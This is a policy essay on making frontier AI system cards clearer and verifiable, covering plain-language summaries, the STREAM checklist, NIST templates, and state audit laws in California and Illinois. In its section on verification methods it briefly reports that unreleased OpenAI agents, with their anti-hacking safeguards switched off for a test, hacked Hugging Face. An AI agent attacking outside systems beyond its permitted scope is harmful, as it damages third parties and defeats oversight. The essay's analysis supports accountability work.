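There is also some direct evidence that short, plain documents about AI help readers. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) tested a short illustrated card on an AI system's risks and benefits against a longer report with much the same content. The participants were 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public chosen to resemble the US population. Each wrote two emails supporting or opposing an AI system in a supermarket, one using the card and one using the report. Two of the researchers scored the emails out of 5 without knowing which document the writer had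 used.

| Readers | Email score with report | Email score with card | Time with report | Time with card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| Members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

Everyone did better with the card, including the experts, so a summary for non-specialists might help specialists as well. However, the card differed from the report in length, layout and color as well as wording, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The systems were also much simpler than a frontier model. One recognized customers' faces at the checkout and the other read license plates. Even with the card, the public's emails scored less than 3 on average.

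Developers may not welcome short documents. Bogucka and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which non-experts found a short model card easier to understand than longer ones, but trusted the AI slightly less after reading it. The case also depends on such duties working once in force, which the records of the Plain Writing Act and the Securities and Exchange Commission's plain-English rule can help test.

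### What a duty might look like

The closest published proposal is in *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience*, a brief by Brooks, Huang and Mace for the Aspen Strategy Group. It proposes that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) design a short, plain-language "policy model card" for policymakers. The card would cover at least the model's purpose, data, performance, known limitations and risks, effects on society, and how it compares with models from other countries. Companies would adopt the card voluntarily, and NIST would publicly recognize those that did. Federal agencies could also require one from their suppliers.

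Brooks and colleagues don't propose a responsible officer, a release deadline, a test with readers or a yearly report. The Plain Writing Act could serve as a model for adding them. The following draft is based on the Act, but it is not an existing bill, and its numbers are illustrative.

1. Each large frontier developer names a senior officer who is responsible for the clarity of its system cards. The officer signs the summary of each card, certifying that it agrees with the technical text and that the company has tested it with readers.
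2. The developer publishes the summary and the full card by the day it makes the model available to a third party. If it corrects the card in a way that affects the summary, it corrects both within five working days and keeps the earlier versions online.
3. The summary comes before the technical text and has no more than 1,500 words. An adult with no training in AI must be able to readily understand and use it.
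4. The developer publishes a completed checklist with the summary.
5. Before release, the developer tests the summary with at least 30 people from outside the company. It publishes the questions and the share of people who answered each one correctly.
6. Once a year, the developer publishes a report with its test results, the passages that readers complained about and the changes it made.

The choice of officer matters. A public list of federal officials under the Act, *Agency programs and contacts*, includes an under secretary and a deputy general counsel, but also a press secretary and a chief of web publishing. A developer's head of communications would be a poor choice, since part of that job is to make the company look good. The officer should have the authority to delay a release until the summary is ready. New York and Illinois will require developers to name contacts, but those contacts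 won't have to vouch for any document.

The officer must certify that the summary agrees with the technical text because simplifying a text can change its meaning. For example, Brooks and colleagues rewrote part of Meta's Llama 3.1 card for lay readers. Their version is easier to read, but it leaves out the amount of training data, about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). It also adds that humans didn't manually monitor the training of the base model, a claim that doesn't appear in the quoted parts of Meta's card.

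The rule on corrections exists because developers keep changing their cards, as OpenAI did with the one for GPT-6 Astra. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a study of AI documentation, describes the opposite problem, that developers rarely update a model's documents after major changes to its abilities or safeguards.

The standard for the summary restores the words that the Senate cut from the Plain Writing Act. The *Plain Language in Contracting Act* (2025), a bill that reached a Senate committee that June, uses similar wording and would require certain federal notices to be written so that a small business "can easily understand" them. The rest of the card could stay technical, as M-11-15 allows for expert readers. Specialists need the details of how a developer ran its tests, and cutting those details to shorten the document would leave outsiders with less to check.

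A summary can also be too simple. The software company SAS designed its model cards with executives in mind, and its paper *A plea for simple easy to understand model cards* (2024) describes a large red "Fail" as a signal for them to call in their technical staff. That works where everyone accepts the pass mark, but a green "Pass" for biological weapons risk would hide the judgment behind the pass mark, which readers most need to know about.

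The checklist could stay short if it covered only the writing. An official might check whether the summary includes the developer's conclusion on each catastrophic risk, a definition of every technical term, and page references for the evidence. The official could also check whether words such as "rarely" and "strong" come with a number or an admission that there isn't one. These checks wouldn't require any knowledge of biology.

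Testing with readers is the most important addition, because it is the only part that directly measures whether people understand the summary. The federal government already has a precedent in the *OMB Memo on Testing and Simplifying Federal Forms*, which encourages agencies to test their forms with the public in advance to find out whether they are confusing. Testers of Anthropic's September card could ask readers whether the company now thinks the risk of catastrophic harm from a misaligned model is higher or lower than before. The correct answer is higher, but a hurried reader of the phrase "low rather than very low" might notice only "low" and feel reassured.

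Such tests needn't cost much. Bogucka and colleagues paid participants about $12 an hour, and at that rate half an hour with each of 235 people would cost about $1,400. A developer that chose its own questions could pick easy ones, so a regulator might want to write a few of them.

Unlike the National Archives' report, the yearly report would include results as well as activities. If only 40% of readers could say who had tested the model, the public would know, and the next report would show whether the company had fixed the problem.

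A clear-writing duty for AI developers would probably need more enforcement than the Plain Writing Act provides. Agency heads answer to the president and Congress, but an AI company has no equivalent superior who can demand a clearer document. Private lawsuits over whether a paragraph was clear would be slow and unpredictable, so it seems reasonable to keep the Act's bar on them. A regulator could instead order a company to rewrite a summary that failed a reader test. New York's new office might be suited to this because it has the power to write rules.

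### Scoring clarity with a formula

Most plain-language laws, by Blasie's account, simply describe the result they want, with phrases such as "understandable by a person of average intelligence". Some use a readability formula instead, because a number is easier to enforce. The best known is the Flesch reading-ease formula, named after the writer Rudolf Flesch:

Score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

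Higher scores mean easier text, and most ordinary writing scores between 0 and 100. For a text with 20 words per sentence and 1.7 syllables per word, the formula subtracts 20.3 and 143.8 and gives about 43. At 25 words per sentence and 1.9 syllables per word, the score is about 21.

State insurance regulators have used the formula for decades. In 1978 their national association, the NAIC, adopted a model law for states to copy. In its 1995 printing, the *Life and Health Insurance Policy Language Simplification Model Act* bars an insurer from issuing a policy that scores below 40, unless the state commissioner allows a lower score. An officer of the insurer must sign a certificate stating either that the policy meets the minimum or that the commissioner should approve it despite a lower score, and the commissioner can ask for proof. This is stricter than the Plain Writing Act, because an insurer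 can't sell a policy that fails.

The minimum readability score for insurance policies varies by state. The NAIC's *Readability Requirements* (2025) lists 40 for many policies in Arizona and Arkansas, 45 in Connecticut and Florida, and 50 for most health policies in Colorado. A policy that scored 43 would pass in Arkansas but fail in Connecticut.

A minimum readability score would suit system cards badly. Words like "evaluation", "capability" and "biological" have five syllables each, and the formula penalizes long words heavily. If a card averaged 1.9 syllables per word, its sentences would have to average about six words to reach 40. The insurance model law deals with this by letting companies exclude medical terms and words that the policy defines. It also counts a group of words ending in a semicolon as a sentence, so an insurer could raise a policy's score by changing its punctuation.

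A good readability score also doesn't show that people understand the text. Ginny Redish, a specialist in document design quoted by CMSWire, compares "I wave my hand" with "I waive my rights". Both get the same score because they have four words and four syllables, but most people find the second harder. Redish and Selzer, in *Place of Readability Formulas in Technical Communication*, argue that the formulas are inadequate for adult readers and distract writers from more important problems. The Canadian government's *Readability formulas, programs and tools* describes a case from Redish's work in which the version with the better score was harder for its readers to understand. These three points all draw on Redish's work, but Flesch himself warned against treating his "little yardstick" as a magic formula, in a passage quoted by Caslon.

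*NAIC Takes on Readability of Insurance Policies*, an undated InsuranceNewsNet article, reported that more than half the states had long had readability standards for insurance policies, yet some regulators and consumer advocates thought most consumers still couldn't understand theirs. Maryland's acting insurance commissioner said her own staff had trouble with the water-damage provisions in homeowners' contracts.

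A readability score is still a useful warning. A developer whose summary scored 15 should probably rewrite it before paying anyone to test it. But the legal standard should be based on what readers can do with the summary.

### Rewriting one sentence

The formula cannot detect a false statement either. Brooks and colleagues quote a sentence that shows why this matters, from the model card for an image-recognition model trained on data from LAION, a nonprofit that publishes huge collections of captioned images. LAION offers a filter to remove harmful images, and according to the card, filtering "strongly reduces the chance for encountering potentially harmful content", though some harmful content may remain.

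Brooks and colleagues also found a figure the card left out. When LAION checked its detection method on 3,000 image-caption pairs, the method correctly tagged only 4 of the 12 harmful ones. An editor could rewrite the sentence with or without that figure.

| Version | Text | Flesch score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One sentence of 35 words, quoted in part above | 24 |
| Plain | The filter removes most harmful content, but some may remain. Take care even in safe mode. | 82 |
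| Plain, with the figure | In a check of 3,000 items, the filter caught 4 of 12 harmful ones. Expect harmful images even in safe mode. | 71 |

The plain version without the figure is the easiest to read and scores highest, but the check contradicts it, because the filter catches a third of harmful images, not most of them. The version with the figure scores lower although it is much more useful.

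Rewriting the sentence to say "most" instead of "strongly reduces" does help. "Strongly reduces" could mean almost anything, but "most" means more than half, so an outsider could check the claim by counting the images. An editor who has to choose between "most" and "some" also has a reason to ask the engineers which is true.

But the editor can't improve the evidence. The sample had only 12 harmful images, and if it was random, a result of 4 out of 12 is consistent with a true detection rate of anywhere from about 10% to 65%. The figure may not even apply to the filter the card describes. Brooks and colleagues took it from a 2021 post about a LAION dataset of 400 million pairs, while the card is for a model whose name refers to a dataset of two billion. They also criticized the card for not mentioning a 2023 study that found child sexual abuse material in LAION's data, and an editor working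 only from the card wouldn't know that the study existed.

The editor could ask LAION to test the current filter on a larger sample. If LAION hadn't done so, an honest, plain sentence would be "We do not know how much harmful content this filter misses."

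## The case for a standard checklist for reporting evaluations

The sentence about LAION's filter improved only because Brooks and colleagues had found a figure that the card left out. A clear-writing duty would give an editor a reason to ask for such a figure, but the developer wouldn't have to supply it. A reporting checklist would require the developer to publish the same facts about every test, such as how many questions it had, which version of the model was tested and how well people did on the same questions, so that readers could judge the result for themselves.

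Clinical researchers already use a reporting checklist, the CONSORT guidelines for trials, and NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, introduced one in 2019. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a similar checklist for reporting AI developers' tests of dangerous abilities. STREAM stands for A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports. The eight researchers were from organizations including METR, Stanford and the biosecurity group SecureBio.

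They argued that developers' reports look like scientific papers but often leave out basic details of method. A report might rate a model "above human average" without saying who the humans were. For its o3 report, OpenAI changed a published benchmark of laboratory questions from multiple choice to open-ended answers. OpenAI wanted a harder and more realistic test, but readers can't compare the new scores with older ones unless they know exactly what changed.

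McCaslin and colleagues also expect a common list to save developers work. Several in-house teams and outside evaluators often contribute to one report under intense time pressure, and with a list each would know in advance what to write down. Many of the sample entries the researchers drafted took only a few sentences.

### STREAM's 28 criteria

The first version of STREAM has 28 criteria in six categories and covers benchmarks of chemical and biological ability. McCaslin and colleagues chose that subject partly because experts seem to agree more about its capability thresholds than about most others. They think extending the list to fields such as cybersecurity would be fairly easy. They collected comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

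| Category | Criteria | Examples of what the developer reports |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger the test is meant to detect; a sample question and answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Number of questions; answer format; who wrote the answer key; how often graders agreed |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Exact model version; which safeguards were active; prompts and tools |
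| Model performance | 3 | Average and best scores; number of runs and the uncertainty in the results |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Who the human comparison group were, or why there wasn't one |
| Results interpretation | 5 | Falsification conditions; time allowed to interpret results before release; notable disagreements |

No single test has to meet all 28 criteria. Three apply only when people grade the answers, and three only when another AI model does. Three more apply if the test has a human baseline, and two if it doesn't. A multiple-choice test needs neither kind of grader, so one with a human baseline has to meet 20.

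Each criterion has a minimum requirement and usually a further requirement for full credit. An entry gets no points if it falls short of the minimum, half a point if it meets only the minimum, and one point if it meets the full requirement.

STREAM requires all of this information to appear in the developer's own report. For example, Anthropic's September card compares Mythos 5.1's virology score with the average for human experts. A card that makes such a comparison must also explain who the experts were, how the testers recruited them and how their test differed from the model's. The developer gets no credit for details that appear only in the benchmark's original paper. This makes cards longer, but readers don't have to search for the evidence.

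The invented entries below show how the scoring works for a harmless subject. A developer wants to know whether a model could guide a beginner through a bicycle repair, and has a multiple-choice test with 240 questions.

| Criterion | No credit | Half credit | Full credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | "We tested the model on a wide range of repair questions." | "The model answered 60 repair questions." | "The model answered 60 of the test's 240 questions, which we drew at random." |
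| What the score can show | "The model scored 40%, which suggests limited ability." | "A low score on this test is strong evidence that a model can't guide a beginner." | "Before testing, we decided that a score below 50% would show that the model can't guide a beginner. People who had never repaired a bicycle averaged 50%, and these questions are easier than real repairs. The model scored 40%." |

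The two criteria work together. A score of 40% on 60 questions is consistent with a true success rate of about 28% to 52%, so the model might be as good as the beginners. The same score on all 240 questions would narrow the range to about 34% to 46%, which is clearly below the cutoff. A reader who knew the score but not the number of questions couldn't tell these results apart.

The full-credit entry in the second row also states in advance what result would have counted against the developer's conclusion, as Mowshowitz had wanted for Anthropic's CB-2 threshold. STREAM likewise requires the developer to state what would falsify the report's overall conclusions and whether it registered those conditions before testing.

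But the first row has a loophole. If the test had only 60 questions, "The model answered 60 repair questions" would earn full credit, because the developer would have no selection to explain. A grader who has only the card can't tell a complete 60-question test from 60 questions that the developer picked because the model did badly on them.

### Details too dangerous to publish

Some details of a biological test could help someone misuse the model, so STREAM lets a developer omit them without losing credit if it shares them with an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute. The report must confirm that the developer shared those specific details and include a statement from the third party about them. The developer can also black out parts of a sample question, as long as readers can still see how complex the task is.

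This is stricter than SB 53, which doesn't require a company to show an outsider what it has redacted. But developers still have a good deal of control under STREAM. McCaslin and colleagues flag criteria that are especially likely to involve dangerous details, and also allow third-party statements for other facts that developers reasonably believe it would be wrong to publish. Readers then have to trust the third party, and a statement that it reviewed the withheld questions means little unless the third party also gives its opinion of them.

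### Full marks for a bad test

A developer could report every fact on the checklist about a test that measures the wrong thing. If all 240 bicycle questions were about the history of manufacturers, a complete report would still score well on the checklist. People might mistake that high score for proof that the model is safe, especially if a regulator or newspaper ranks companies by their totals.

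McCaslin and colleagues accept that their standard measures only reporting. They write that a report can comply even if its evaluations are "highly flawed", as long as it gives outsiders the information they need to see the flaws. They also write that nobody should use the standard directly to judge whether a model is safe. They tried to make the list hard to satisfy with empty text. For example, they replaced vague questions, such as whether a report describes how the test was developed, with specific ones about the question-writers' experience and whether anyone had independently reviewed the answer key.

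This answer works well for flaws that the required facts reveal. Anyone who read a sample question about bicycle manufacturers would see the problem. To get full credit for threat relevance, a developer must also disclose major limitations of the test. If Anthropic reported under STREAM on the DNA-fragment test it plans to drop, it would have to disclose its doubts about the scores.

Errors that the developer hasn't noticed are harder for a checklist to catch. OpenAI's staff could have completed an entry in good faith for the incorrect HealthBench scores in the GPT-6 Astra card. Deliberate deception is harder still to catch. McCaslin and colleagues argue for openness by citing Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests, and Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx. A checklist might have exposed a gap in Merck's reports, but Volkswagen could have filled one in with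 false results.

The answer also assumes that someone with the right expertise will read the report. A law based on STREAM should therefore require the facts without setting a minimum total score, because companies would probably advertise the total as a safety rating.

### Evaluation Cards

Using STREAM takes developers some work, and documentation forms like it haven't been widely adopted. In *Evaluation Cards*, Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid that problem with software that assembles records from published information. It combines public data about models, a shared collection of test results, and benchmark descriptions that another program generates with a language model. When the paper came out in June 2026, the system covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results.

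Its main feature is a way of tracing a score. Companies and leaderboards usually report a model, a benchmark and a number, as in "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH". But several tests are called MATH, and each may have parts of different difficulty. The system breaks such a claim into five levels.

| Level | What it identifies | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | A group of related benchmarks | MATH |
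| Composite | A collection that presents several benchmarks together, if there is one | Artificial Analysis, an independent tester |
| Benchmark | One test with its own questions and scoring method | MATH-500 |
| Split | A part of that test | Advanced math |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

This path identifies 0.994 as an accuracy score on the advanced part of one test. A rival's score on a related test, or on an easier part of the same test, has a different path, so readers are less likely to treat the two scores as equivalent. The software also matches different names for the same model, such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4", so that one model's results aren't split across several records.

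The system attaches four signals to these records, each with its own limits:

- **Reproducibility** concerns whether an outsider has the settings needed to run the test again. For an ordinary benchmark these are the model's temperature, which controls how much its answers vary, and the maximum length of an answer. Tests of agents, models that carry out tasks with tools, need three more items, including the evaluation plan. The signal doesn't cover hardware or the random seed.
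- **Reporting completeness** is a score from 0 to 1 for how much of a 28-field record on the benchmark is filled in. The fields are different from STREAM's 28 criteria and include the benchmark's goals, scoring and known limitations.
- **Provenance** identifies whether the developer or an outsider reported the score, and lists known risks in using the benchmark. It relies on evaluators to describe their own relationship to the developer.
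- **Comparability** warns readers when scores for the same model and test differ by more than 5%, and lists differences in how the testers ran it.

The 5% threshold is crude because the software applies it to tests of every size. Suppose two organizations each gave the same model a different random set of 60 bicycle questions from a large pool, and the model's true success rate was 40%. The two scores would differ by more than five percentage points about half the time by chance. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the signal does not account for this kind of variation.

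Readers can choose between two views of the same record. The research view lists missing settings by name. The summary view, meant for regulators and other non-specialists, describes them in plain language, such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Ghosh and colleagues interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists, and everyone in the policy group wanted clear takeaways because they had little time to piece together technical details. The summary view could therefore serve some purposes of a clear-writing duty without anyone rewriting a system card.

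Ghosh and colleagues differ from STREAM in how they try to keep readers from mistaking a high score for proof of quality. They describe their completeness score as a measure of "adequacy not rigor", and they don't assign letter grades, pass marks or rankings. But because the score runs from 0 to 1, anyone could still publish a ranking of benchmarks based on it.

Evaluation Cards would do little for the most sensitive parts of a system card. The software collects only published results, so it would miss a developer's private biology test. Most published results also lack the settings needed to repeat the test. The software leaves most decisions testers make beforehand, such as what score would change their minds, to separate registration systems. STREAM covers both private tests and advance decisions, so the two tools are more useful together.

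### NIST's draft standard

A government-backed standard is also under way. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), published in July, is the first full public draft for NIST, the US standards agency. It covers AI models of every kind and the datasets developers use to train or test them.

The draft doesn't cover whole AI systems. NIST originally considered including them, but its *Extended Outline* (2025) proposed the narrower scope. Amironesei and Dunietz explain that documentation practices for systems are less mature. They define a model as only its architecture and parameters, which leaves out filters that check its output. This is a serious gap for system cards, because the blocks that distinguish Claude Fable 5.1 from Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, would fall outside the template to the extent that they depend on separate filters.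 The Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, urged NIST to give clearer guidance on documenting systems, according to the CADE Project's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*.

The model template has eight fields: identifying details, intended use, usage rights, design, training, evaluation, maintenance and governance. Only the identifying details are mandatory. Evaluation is optional in the basic template and recommended in a more detailed default version, which Amironesei and Dunietz call a profile. Even in the profile, outside testing and estimates of uncertainty are optional. A developer could therefore claim to meet the standard with a document that contained no test results.

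The template is more useful for putting information in a predictable place. If a document includes evaluation results, the evaluation field must contain or reference them, so a reader could compare two companies' results without searching hundreds of pages. SB 53 has no such rule. The draft also recommends a machine-readable version alongside the human-readable one. Illinois could use the template's fields as a starting point for the format of its machine-readable risk summaries.

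Anyone can write a profile that makes optional fields mandatory, but a profile can't relax a requirement. New York's new office, for example, might write one for frontier models that requires STREAM's facts for each biological test. The EU has taken a more direct approach with its Model Documentation Form.

Amironesei and Dunietz recommend that public documents be as plain and concise as feasible, and that organizations test them with readers where this serves their goals. Because more detail can make a document harder to use, they suggest separate versions for different audiences. Partnership on AI, in *Shaping AI Transparency Processes with NIST*, had argued that transparency becomes "performative" when people can't interpret the documents. Amironesei and Dunietz also advise against making one person responsible for all the documentation, because the knowledge is spread across many teams.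 A senior officer could still sign the summary, as long as the people who ran the tests supplied the facts.

According to its project page, NIST took comments until September 16, 2026, and planned to follow them with a revision that might be final. It then intends to submit the document to INCITS/AI, a private-sector-led committee that represents the United States in international AI standards work. If that committee proposes the standard and the international body accepts it, experts from other countries will be able to change it. Any resulting standard will be voluntary.

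A documentation template can't ensure that tests are run well, but NIST has separate drafts on how to do that. It asked for comments on one of them, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, by March 31, 2026. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reported that the guide advises evaluators to start by documenting what they want to measure and how they will use the results. The guide also warns that automated benchmarks suit structured tasks with verifiable answers better than subjective tasks or those that involve people.

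A newer draft covers uplift, which is how much a model improves people's performance on a task compared with the tools they already have. Researchers often measure it by randomly assigning people to use either the model or only ordinary tools. STREAM's first version isn't designed for these studies, although they come closer than multiple-choice tests to showing whether a model would help someone do something dangerous. NIST opened the draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for comment on November 24, with a deadline of February 22. SI stands for "super intelligence", the term that a recent executive order tells federal agencies to use instead of AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

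A voluntary standard could still become binding in California, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. A company that promised in its framework to document every model to the finished NIST standard would break state law if it didn't. But because the standard requires so little, the company could keep that promise without publishing any test scores.

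## The case for outside verification of what developers publish

A developer could fill in every line of STREAM's checklist with wrong results, and a reader with only the card couldn't tell. Supporters of outside verification therefore want someone who doesn't work for the developer to examine the model, the test records or the decisions behind the card.

The case for outside verification owes much to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report by Miles Brundage and colleagues. They looked at how far AI developers could make verifiable claims about their systems and how well other people could assess those claims. In their terms, a developer earns trust by providing evidence for its claims, and it is trustworthy if it routinely provides enough evidence. They didn't think this covered everything people should expect of a developer. For example, a company could prove that its model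 helps people make weapons and still sell it.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argued that publishing more wouldn't be enough, because some details should stay secret and others mean little to people without the expertise to interpret them. Public documents also rarely reveal whether a company softened or withheld bad results. For example, Anthropic removed many measurements it considered sensitive from the public version of its August Risk Report, and an editor or checklist could not restore them.

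Financial auditors read confidential records and publish a conclusion, and Brundage and colleagues want the same for AI. In a frontier AI audit, as they define it, outsiders with deep, secure access to non-public information rigorously verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards.

### Trust but verify

California came close to requiring audits twice. SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers to assess their models' risks and adopt safeguards before release, subject to third-party audits. Governor Newsom vetoed it and convened a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the group recommended a "trust but verify" approach.

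The group's main historical example was the tobacco industry, which concealed what it knew about smoking and lung cancer. The group concluded that "transparency alone is insufficient" and that independent checks were needed to verify what companies say. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, quoted this passage.

SB 53 drew heavily on the group's work. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed adding yearly audits of whether developers had followed their own safety protocols. The audits would have started in 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The law Newsom signed that September does not require audits.

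The version of the bill before the committee would also have required developers to disclose how much time and access outside testers had before release, whether the testers were independent, and what limits the developer had placed on their work or on what they could say publicly. The final law requires only a summary of the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. A developer can therefore report that a well-known organization tested its model without mentioning, for example, that the testers had only four days and couldn't publish their findings.

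Analysts disagree about whether SB 53 still deserves the name "trust but verify." *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie report on implementing SB 53, describes the law as a division of labor. Companies, which hold most of the expertise, design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check the companies' claims. A year earlier, Americans for Responsible Innovation had argued that the law contains no systematic way to check those claims, so enforcement would depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

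The law gives officials no routine access to the evidence behind a transparency report, which supports the critics. But the two sides disagree less than they seem to, since Singer and colleagues also think California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models, and they call SB 53 a first step.

### What each method can confirm

Outsiders can check a developer's claims in four main ways, and each one suits different claims.

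| Method | What the checker sees | What it can confirm | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | The model itself | A test score, or that the model can do a particular thing | Abilities the testers failed to draw out; models the company keeps in-house |
| Audit | Internal records and unredacted documents | That the company did what the law or its own framework requires | Dangers that the framework doesn't address |
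| Confidential filing to government | The developer's private summary | That officials and the public got the same account | Anything the developer left out of both |
| Whistleblower report | What an employee knows | A particular event or omission | Anything that no employee notices or dares to report |

Testing gives much stronger evidence that a model has a capability than that it lacks one. An outside tester who gets a model to break into a computer network has shown that it can, but a failed attempt may be due to poor elicitation.

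Confidential filings matter mainly for models that the public never sees. Narayan (2026) points out in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that developers often run more advanced models internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Most of the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were copies of an unreleased research model that no system card covered. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards against hacking for a test.

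Illinois will also require large developers to submit the regular summaries of internal-use risks that they must already send to California. Both states keep the summaries out of public records, and Illinois limits access to officials who need the information. Companies can be more candid when their filings are confidential, but each filing is still the developer's own account. Without the underlying data, an official can check only whether it matches other documents. Narayan suggests that states could pool such filings through a secure platform that financial regulators already use, which would at least let officials in several states compare them.

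Whistleblowers can reveal what the other methods are bad at finding, such as a test that a company ran and then left out of the card. Under the Illinois law, a developer can't use contracts or company rules to stop covered employees from reporting violations. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the employee who made the report monthly updates on the investigation.

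However, the protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who came across a false claim might not qualify. Outside testers aren't employees, so it doesn't cover them. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have barred developers from using contracts to stop outside evaluators from taking their concerns to the Attorney General.

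### Illinois's yearly audit

From 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers to undergo yearly audits, the first that any state has imposed on them. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays for the audit but can't make the payment depend on the result.

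In return, the auditor gets all the materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises, and can forbid copying or even note-taking. The auditor's report must contain seven things, according to the text from the Illinois General Assembly:

1. whether the developer has substantially complied;
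2. any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement;
3. a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out the rules;
4. the people who worked on the audit;
5. how the auditor manages conflicts of interest, and any that its staff have;
6. the audit's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed;
7. the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

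Within 30 days the developer must publish a short summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and the Attorney General. It must keep the unredacted version for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

The audit could examine the truth of a system card more closely than its description as a compliance check suggests, because it covers the Act's whole section on frameworks and transparency reports, including the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. For example, a developer might write that outside testers found the model gave no serious help with biological weapons. Readers with only the public card could not check this, but an auditor who read the testers' full report and found the opposite would have to consider whether the developer had broken the ban.

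But the Act doesn't define "substantially complied", so two competent auditors could reach different verdicts on the same company. Before the bill passed, a representative of the trade association TechNet objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, which passed the House unanimously.

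Scott Wisor, policy director of Secure AI, helped shape the bill but sees a different weakness in it. A developer could do everything it promised, and the auditor could confirm this, yet the model might still be too risky to release. Wisor calls the law a huge step forward and wants the next one to have outside evaluators judge a model's risks and whether it is ready for release.

Under the state laws, each company writes its own framework, so a clean audit means less when the framework is weak. Brundage and colleagues would reduce this problem by having auditors compare a company's practices with applicable regulations and industry best practice as well as with its own policies. California may eventually do something similar, if legislators adopt the baseline state standards that Newsom's advisers recommended in November.

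The law firm Cooley, in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), also warns developers that an audit report can become a roadmap for regulators, because it shows them unresolved risks and gaps between a company's policies and its practices. Cooley advises companies to review the role of legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers out of court. From the public's point of view, giving regulators this information is much of the reason to have an audit. But the warning suggests that companies might respond by putting less in writing or routing sensitive discussions through their lawyers.

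### How much an audit can rule out

Two audits can reach the same favorable conclusion after very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much confidence to place in a conclusion.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an ordinary interface, with safeguards on and off; some internal documents | Some honest mistakes |
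| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals; samples of training and test logs; records of decisions and past incidents; staff across several teams | More mistakes, including gaps between policy and practice |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The full internals of all models, and any area of concern | Subtle errors and some deliberate deception |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The company's systems, computing hardware and governance | Any materially significant deception |

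In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the highest level anyone had achieved, and expected AAL-2 to become possible by the middle of the year. They recommended AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies with the most advanced systems. The two highest levels weren't yet feasible. An audit using today's methods might therefore have found the misconfigured HealthBench test in the GPT-6 Astra card, but it would probably miss a determined fraud like Volkswagen's.

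At AAL-2, the auditor reruns a sample of the developer's own tests to verify that they happened as described. Suppose a card reports 100 tests, five of them with serious errors, and the auditor reruns ten chosen at random. The chance of picking at least one of the five is about 42%. Rerunning 30 tests would raise it to about 84%, but many tests are slow, and some need teams of human experts, so an auditor would do better to concentrate on the tests that support the developer's conclusions about catastrophic risk. The auditor can also compare statistical signatures to confirm that the audited model is the one that customers use.

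The Illinois audit doesn't match any one level. Like AAL-2, it requires a detailed look at internal controls, but the Act doesn't explicitly mention access to the model. An auditor could argue that the model is among the "materials reasonably necessary" for the work, and a developer could argue that a compliance audit needs only documents.

A correct finding about one system can also mislead people about the whole company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and give several ways it can happen. An auditor might examine the best-behaved product while a riskier version runs elsewhere. For example, someone might check Claude Fable 5.1 and assume the results hold for Mythos 5.1, which has fewer blocks. A developer might change a filter or give the model a new tool after the audit ends. Components that are safe on their own can be unsafe together. And strong protections on a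 public product do little good if thieves can steal the model's weights from a poorly secured training system.

For these reasons, they want auditors to study the company as a whole and list the assumptions behind each conclusion. A conclusion should lapse when any of its assumptions stops being true. A yearly audit is slow by this standard. Anthropic released three versions of Claude Fable between June and early December 2026, so an audit of the first would have described an outdated product within three months.

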